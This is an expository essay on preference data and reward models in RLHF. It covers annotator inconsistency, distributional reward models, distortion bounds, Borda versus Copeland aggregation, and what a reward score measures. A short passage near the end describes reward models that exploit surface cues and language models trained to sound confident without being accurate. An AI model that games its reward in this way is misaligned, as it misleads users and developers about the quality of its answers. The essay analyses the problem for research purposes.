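| 80% favor A by 1.946, 20% favor B by 10 | 70% | 58% | 17.5% | −0.44 |
| 70% favor A by 10, 30% favor B by 10 | 70% | 58% | almost never | 4.00 |

Most preference datasets don't allow this check, because the same person rarely judges the same response twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used two datasets that come closer: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a conflict if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).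 The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56 per cent of her similar pairs, so more consistent annotators must have contributed most of the pairs.

The figures come from ratings rather than comparisons, so they don't measure how often people would change their minds about which of two responses is better. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will contradict her earlier ratings but still rank the responses in the same order.

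The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that may be justified. Of the 673 pairs of ratings, 392 concern prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues expected to differ in harmfulness. The other 281 concern prompts that mean the same thing in different words. In 29 per cent of these 281 pairs, the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and in 17 per cent they differed by more than 30. One annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

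For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to the same response to the same prompt. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed another four to measurement problems and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only cases with conflicting scores, their sample can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves about identical responses.

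The classification is Ghafouri and colleagues' own, and the scores alone don't support it. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They call this a non-attitude because a greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference. But the person might have made a mistake or used the scale differently each time. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. They count this as a constructed preference, since the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. On the fluctuating-taste reading, this person had a real preference each time, and it changed.

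Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably treat an annotator's choice of A over B in 75 per cent of contexts as a weak preference. But they object that random utility models treat this annotator the same as someone who has no preference at all, or someone who reacts to wording that the model should ignore.

A developer who drops inconsistent annotators to remove noise also loses some of the disagreement, because many of those annotators have more permissive views. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and dropping the inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common rating. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly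 everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, but the filter removes the same people either way.

Annotators who each answer consistently may still be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement may then be about the word rather than about what they want from a chatbot.

### A distribution of scores for each response

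The method called distributional preference learning replaces a response's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits the probabilities

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. This is Thurstone's law with a separate dispersion for each response and no correlation between them.

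Comparisons can show how much a response's scores vary, because one with widely varying scores wins less reliably against weak rivals. Suppose A and D each win half their comparisons with each other, but A beats C 76 per cent of the time and D beats C only 62 per cent of the time. A model that gives each response a single score can't fit these results, because A and D would need equal scores and would then beat C equally often. The distributional model fits them if A and D have a mean of 1, C has a mean of 0, and the standard deviations are 3 for D and 1 for A and C. A second version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can also represent a response that some people love and others hate.

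*Distributional Preference Learning* first tries the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth their own number, while the rest are worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a factor the model cannot observe. The option at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than the option at 0.7. But its Borda score is only 50 per cent, against 80 per cent for the option at 0.7, so the ordinary fit ranks it lower. The distributional model correctly produces wide distributions for the options whose value depends on the hidden factor.

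A more realistic test uses a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model does not receive the criterion. To measure how much this matters, the researchers calculate

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

An r² of 1 would mean that the responses alone account for all the variation in the estimated scores. In the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data is good evidence that the method detected the conflict between the criteria. The individual r² values are harder to interpret, because the two versions gave such different figures for the same helpfulness data.

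A developer can use the distributions to avoid responses with a high average score but a serious drawback under one criterion. The researchers tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of the prompts. The second version of the distributional model made this mistake for 32 per cent when it ranked answers by their mean scores, but for only 13 per cent when it ranked them by the first percentile of their distributions. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66 per cent of the time with either ranking, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

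However, a response could get a wide distribution because annotators disagree about it or because each of them finds it hard to judge. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the model's input, including an annotator's own noise.

### How much average utility can be lost

Comparisons that cannot always identify the best response might still lead to a fairly good one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how bad the result can be. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is therefore perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that in the worst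 case the method achieves only half of the possible average utility.

Let η be 1/λ, so that a larger η means less noise. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

This is about 1.08 when η is 1, 2.53 when η is 5 and 5.00 when η is 10. Less noise makes the problem worse. When choices are noisy, how often a person picks a response depends on how much she likes it, but when there is hardly any noise, a slight preference and an intense one both produce the same answer nearly every time.

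The proof uses a population like this. Suppose η is 5. A fifth of the people get a utility of 1 from a special response and 0 from any other. The rest get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. When the special response is compared with another, the minority picks it 99.3 per cent of the time and the majority 37.8 per cent, so the special response wins 50.1 per cent of its comparisons. A tiny adjustment would make this exactly 50 per cent. The other responses also split evenly among themselves. With one answer per person, nobody can find the special response except by luck, even though its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for every other response.

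How close a method comes to this limit depends on how it uses the comparisons. If nothing restricts how far training can move the language model, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the limit above (6.4 when η is 5). Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. Instead of giving each response a score, it looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix.

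In practice, developers keep the trained model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues found that under this constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C that the starting model hardly ever writes. Training can therefore only shift the model between A and B, whose scores depend almost entirely on how often annotators preferred each to C. A tiny minority that loves B can raise B's win rate against C above A's, and the trained model then writes B even though A has far higher average utility.

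Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attribute the exponential growth to the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model writes. They found that without this mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate. With a mismatch, they describe some loss as unavoidable but relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Disagreement alone therefore does not make RLHF fail badly on average, though the loss at η = 5 in the worked example remains.

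These are worst cases, and actual populations may be much easier to serve. The limit of 1 on everyone's utility also matters because it prevents any one person's intense preference from outweighing all the others. Someone who thinks the low-income students have far more at stake than the limit allows would not find the bounds reassuring.

### Data that would separate the sources

The most direct way to separate noise from disagreement is to ask each annotator the same question twice. The share who pick A both times equals the average, across all annotators, of the squared probability of picking A. Subtracting the square of the pooled probability gives the variance of these probabilities across annotators. In the population with the intense minority, 61.25 per cent pick A both times, so the variance is 0.6125 − 0.7² = 0.1225 and the standard deviation is 35 percentage points.

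A few repetitions, however, cannot show how strong an intense preference is. Someone who favors B by 5 picks A about once in 149 comparisons, and someone who favors it by 10 about once in 22,000. Yet this difference decides whether average utility favors A or B in the example. Gölz and colleagues point out that many noisy answers from the same person about each pair would be enough to recover her utilities up to a constant, but people remember their earlier answers, as Davidson and Marschak's students did. A reversal also doesn't show whether her taste changed or she made a mistake. Even Birnbaum's true-and-error method separates the two only by assuming that taste stays fixed between the repetitions.

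Repeating a question also cannot expose annotators who misreport on purpose, because they can give the same false answer every time. Annotators who disagree may have a reason to misreport, because the fit ranks by Borda score. Of the five annotators in the earlier example, three ranked A over B over C, but B got the highest score. If those three had claimed to rank C above B, A would have won 60 per cent of its comparisons, C 50 per cent and B 40 per cent, so their favorite would have come first.

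Asking each annotator about two different pairs, instead of the same pair twice, prevents them from repeating a remembered answer. Suppose each pair contains a long response and a short one. In one population, nobody cares about length. In another, half the people always want the long response and the other half always want the short one. With one answer per person, both populations split evenly. With two answers per person, half the people in the first population pick one long response and one short one, while nobody in the second does.

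Halpern and colleagues report that, in models where utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences under mild conditions. A developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average utility. For example, a developer who cares about equality would choose a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 over one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, even though the averages are equal. One comparison per person would not provide enough information to make that choice.

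The developer has to record which answers came from the same person and use that information. Gölz and colleagues show that their limit still applies to RLHF and Nash learning even when each person makes several comparisons, because these methods use only the pooled shares.

In a third design, annotators pick the best of three responses. Their answers can reveal that A and B appeal to the same people even if every pair splits evenly. In that case, C may be the favorite of half the annotators and A and B of a quarter each, as with the train and the two buses. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that, in a certain class of models, best-of-three choices identify essentially everything about the distribution of utilities. But these choices do not show whether the utilities belong to a group that disagrees or to one annotator whose taste changes.

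Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each answer takes. They use the drift-diffusion model, in which a larger utility difference makes answers faster. If an indifferent annotator takes ten seconds on average and everyone favors A by 0.847, choices of A and choices of B both average 9.4 seconds. In the population with the intense minority, choices of A average 7.7 seconds and choices of B average 3.9, because most choices of B come from the minority, who answer in about two seconds.

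Their estimator counts an answer for A as positive and an answer for B as negative, then weights each by its speed. In this example, an answer after two seconds gets about 26 times the weight of an answer after ten, and an answer after twenty seconds gets almost none. Echenique and colleagues proved that, in expectation, the average of these weighted answers equals the average utility difference, however the annotators' utilities are distributed. Each person has to answer only once and can remain anonymous.

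The weights depend on how much evidence annotators gather before they answer, which the developer doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate this threshold from how rare very fast answers are. On artificial data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, their method did as well as one given the threshold, while a method that used only the choices remained biased however much data it had. Standard datasets of chatbot comparisons do not yet include response times, so they could not test the method on those.

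The method also assumes that all annotators share the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues compare to giving everyone the same scale parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. If some annotators hurry because their pay depends on how many comparisons they finish, their haste will make the estimator overestimate the strength of their preferences.

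## What a reward score can be said to measure under each reading

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores whether annotators' answers vary because of mistakes, changing taste or disagreement. A developer who says what the scores measure therefore adds a claim about the annotators. Published accounts contain four such claims: the score may represent a quality everyone is trying to judge, how strongly people prefer a response on average, the result of a vote, or only a forecast of which response an annotator will pick.

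### How developers describe the score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They treated reward as a hidden factor that explains the choices, and compared it to a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. They also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because they expected people to make some mistakes however large the difference in reward was.

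This tremble limits how much a careless answer can add to the loss. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, an answer that picks the option scored 10 lower adds a loss of 10. With the tremble, no answer has a probability below 5 per cent, so none can add more than 3.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, using a reward model fitted to predict which output their annotators would prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they wrote that this procedure aligned the language model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

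*Llama 2* (2023) describes the reward score both as an indication of a response's quality and as an estimate of "the true reward function (human preference)". These could differ, since people may prefer a flattering answer to a good one. Meta's annotators also rated how much better the chosen response was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta added a margin to the loss that pushed the two responses' scores further apart when the rating was stronger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to ignore such ratings and record only which response was chosen.

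Several accounts make weaker claims about what a reward score measures. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the score as a way to predict which of two new responses would win. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth and that reasonable annotators may disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model a proxy and advises against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) still assumes a hidden quality. Its ideal score is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the labels reveal the "true weights" only indirectly.

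### What would refute each claim

If the score measures a **common quality**, annotators must share one ranking, and their errors must not favor either response. This reading would be refuted if dissenters gave the same answer when asked again, and still gave it after someone pointed out anything they had missed. Frequent disagreement alone would not refute it, because errors also cause disagreement.

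If the score measures **average strength of preference**, noise must be equally large for every annotator and every pair. An independent measure of strength that ranked the pairs differently would count against this reading. Llama 2's ratings give it some support. Meta's safety reward model picked the same response as the annotator 94.3 per cent of the time when she had called it significantly better, but only 55.3 per cent when she had called the difference negligible or was unsure. Annotators also agreed with each other more when the responses were more distinct. But an annotator may call a response "significantly better" because the difference is easy to see, even if it matters little to her.

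The claim that the score is a **tally of votes** requires no explanation of why people differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes this view of pooled data. It denies that the fit recovers a neutral "human preference" and treats the score as a summary of a rule for combining answers. That rule depends on the developer's sampling of comparisons and choice of loss. The claim is false if the scores do not follow the developer's stated rule, as when a linear reward model reverses a unanimous preference. It is also false if the comparisons came from the wrong voters. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* notes that preference data often come from language models acting as judges rather than from people.

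A **predictor of labels** requires even fewer assumptions. Pukdee and colleagues define its target as the probability that one response wins a comparison with another, without assuming that hidden scores exist. It requires only that future labels come from the same kind of source as past ones, which a developer can test on labels kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent for the new group and 72.4 per cent for the annotators in the training groups.

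The annotators agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, which limits how high those figures could be if the test pairs were similar. Even a model that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen annotator at most 84 per cent of the time. It would reach 84 per cent if every pair split the annotators in the same proportion, but only 73 per cent if they were unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided about the rest.

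### Replacing split answers with the majority's

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, and the developer records this as a plain win for A.

If the score measures a common quality, keeping only the majority label for each pair can make the data more accurate. When five annotators each have an independent 70 per cent chance of picking the better response, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. Whether this discards useful information depends on the kind of error. If errors become rarer as the difference in quality grows, the split indicates how large the difference is, and a 70–30 pair should not get the same label as a 95–5 pair. If all errors are trembles, which are equally likely whatever the size of the difference, the developer loses nothing by discarding the split.

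If the score is a tally of votes, the replacement changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit then follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule. The Copeland rule ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority. For the five annotators who disagreed about three responses, this change moved the highest score from B to A. A developer may have good reasons to prefer the Copeland rule, but adopting it does not clean the data.

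Someone who wants to measure average strength of preference should keep the split in annotators' votes, because a majority label hides both the size of the minority and how much its members care. Majority labels work for predicting the majority's verdict, but a model trained on them will be far too confident about what one annotator will say.

### Discarding close pairs

Meta removed pairs with similar responses from the training data for Llama 3. Developers can often learn little from such pairs, as Llama 2's near-chance accuracy on them suggests. But two responses can be almost identical, with one digit making a calculation wrong in one of them. The filter may remove such a pair even though annotators who notice the digit will agree about which response is better.

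Developers may also discard pairs that divide the annotators, a practice that Ghafouri and colleagues criticize. Suppose a developer shows each pair to three people and keeps it only if all three agree. If everyone judges the same quality with logit errors, a pair that splits 70–30 will split about 93–7 in the data that remain, because requiring unanimity cubes the odds of 7 to 3. This triples every score difference without changing the ranking, so the developer can correct the scores by dividing them by three.

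When people disagree, the same filter can change which response scores highest. In a large population where 60 per cent rank A over B over C and 40 per cent rank B over C over A, the ordinary fit scores B 0.305 above A. If the developer keeps only the comparisons on which three randomly chosen people agree, A scores 0.33 above B. The filter exaggerates A's 60–40 lead over B and removes most comparisons of A with B or C, but keeps every comparison of B with C.

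Discarding close pairs can still make sense if the developer only wants to predict clear cases. Pukdee and colleagues found that scores are easier to learn when the margins between responses are larger and when the set of comparisons is well connected, but discarding close pairs may remove the ones that connect the set. Training may also depend on close pairs, because when a reward model has to choose between several answers from the same language model, many of the differences may be slight. Llama 2's helpfulness model was right about only 61 per cent of the pairs that annotators rated "slightly better".

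### One best response or a spread

To train Llama 2, Meta's researchers generated several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward score and trained the language model on it. They later added reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty can keep the model producing a range of responses to a prompt instead of only one.

The width of the spread depends on β, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and A's score is 0.847 higher, the trained model matches the annotators' 70–30 split when β is 1, but gives A 98.6 per cent of the time when β is 5.

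If A is better and the annotators who chose B were mistaken, the developer has no reason to reproduce their mistakes. He should move towards the highest-scoring response as far as he trusts the scores. He should not trust them completely, because choosing the highest of many scores favors responses that the reward model overrates. Meta's researchers gave this as one reason for the penalty.

When users disagree, varying the response at random satisfies fewer of them than always giving the majority's choice. If 70 per cent of users want A and the model always gives A, 70 per cent get what they want. If it gives A 70 per cent of the time at random and B otherwise, only 58 per cent do on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The same calculation applies to one user whose taste changes. Varying the response would help if the model could match it to the person or the occasion, but a single score contains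 no information about who wants B or when.

Choosing responses at random can still be useful for other reasons. Someone who asks several times for poem ideas probably wants different ones, and a developer may think it fair for a minority to get its preferred answer some of the time. On the voting view, the developer can either always give the response with the most support or choose responses at random in proportion to their support. Someone concerned with average strength of preference would pick the response with the highest average utility, which fewer people may choose. Predicting labels gives no reason to prefer any of these policies.

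### Treating a score gap as an amount

The size of score gaps matters when training a language model, because training maximizes the average score over many prompts. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators prefer a tidier layout for one answer, and 60 per cent prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice. The score gaps are 2.197 and 0.405. A change to the model that improved the layout on one prompt but made the advice less safe on five equally common prompts would still raise the average score.

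Read as a forecast, a gap of 2.197 means only that an annotator will pick the tidier layout 90 per cent of the time. Read as a vote, it means that a large majority of annotators prefer the tidier layout. If the gap measures a common quality, it does so in units of noise, so we can compare it with the gap for medical advice only if layout and medical advice are equally hard to judge. They probably are not, since an untidy layout is easy to see. Only the claim that the gap measures average strength of preference would justify trading one gap against the other, and that claim also requires the noise to be equal.

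Llama 2's margins used annotators' own ratings of strength, so they might seem to solve this problem. With a margin m, the loss for a comparison is

ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)).

If annotators split 70–30 in favour of A and every answer has a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap between the scores rises from 0.847 to 1.43. As a forecast, a gap of 1.43 would mean that 81 per cent prefer A. The margin therefore makes the gap a worse estimate of the log odds, even if it helps the model predict which option most annotators prefer.

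The margin also captures strength of preference only partly. Suppose the 70 per cent think A is slightly better, with no margin, while the 30 per cent think B is significantly better, with a margin of 3. A's lead falls to 0.35. Raising the minority's margin further cannot reduce the lead below 0.29, because each answer favouring B has a limited effect on the scores. In this setting, a minority smaller than one third cannot put B first, however much its members care. Meta's researchers reported that the margin improved accuracy, but predicting the winner more accurately is not evidence that the gaps between scores measure strength.

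Developers sometimes use the level of a score as well as the gap between two scores. Meta's researchers treated responses with a safety score below 0.15 as potentially unsafe. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine the level of a score, so a cut-off like this needs a separate check. The researchers reported that 89 per cent of the responses below the cut-off were unsafe, and that 55 per cent of all unsafe responses fell below it.

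### The case for the standard practice

The strongest evidence for fitting one score to pooled comparisons is that it has worked. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is much easier for people to recognize than to specify. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85 per cent of the time over those of the original GPT-3 of the same size. Annotators who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so whatever the scores measured, training on them produced answers that other people also liked better.

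When annotators largely agree, the choice between the four claims matters little. If they share one ranking and make logit errors, the common quality, average strength, Borda and Copeland rankings are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that many annotations reflect preferences, accept that disagreement is mostly random error when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views and can express them through the task. They think many comparisons with clear differences in quality meet these conditions.

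A defender can also say that prediction needs no theory of preference. A developer can check predictions against new answers without knowing why annotators differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging reward models by their held-out accuracy, their calibration and the behavior of the language model trained with them.

This defense works for the reward model as a predictor, but developers also train language models to raise its score. In doing so, they assume that a response more likely to win is a better one to give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A good predictor will learn this, and a language model trained on its scores may then become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues predictive of the chosen response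 in their training data. These cues help the models predict labels, but relying on them is a failure if the score was supposed to measure quality. The researchers tried to correct this by reweighting the training pairs, which makes sense only if they wanted the score to do more than match the labels.

### The case against it

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that an annotator has a "true reward function" in her head for the reward model to recover. They point out that developers usually ask her how well a response meets some criterion, such as following instructions or avoiding harm. She judges the response by that criterion, so her answer need not match what she would like to read or what she thinks best overall.

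For example, users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. If the developer wants to know what users would enjoy, he can count their answers equally. If he wants to know whether the chatbot should generate the stories, the answers leave out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. The answers are the same in both cases, so counting them more accurately would not help him decide.

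Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single score assumes people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone may be unable to rank living in severe poverty in a democracy against moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She need not be indifferent, since a small improvement to one option would decide the choice if she were, and it might not. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, but left those answers out of the data. They recorded "equally good" as an even split. An annotator who has to choose will give an answer whether she is indifferent or unable to compare the responses, and fitting the reward model counts that answer as evidence about which response scores higher.

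These objections do not rule out every use of reward models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can be adequate for a limited task, such as help with math homework, where people usually know how to weigh correctness against length. For a general assistant, they want developers to use preferences as data about standards for good assistance, and they think the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. They add that existing methods already work partly in this way, although developers describe them as alignment with preferences. People will disagree about the standards too, and the proposal leaves open the difficult problem of how to settle those disagreements.

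Their account also gives "error" a clearer meaning than it has in most of the choice models. An annotator asked to judge whether a response follows the instructions is wrong if she overlooks one of them, whatever she prefers. The majority can be wrong by the same standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that for judgments of harm, developers might choose the annotators whom the harm would affect most directly, since they often know more about it. If those people are a minority in a general pool, replacing split answers with the majority's would discard the better-informed judgments.
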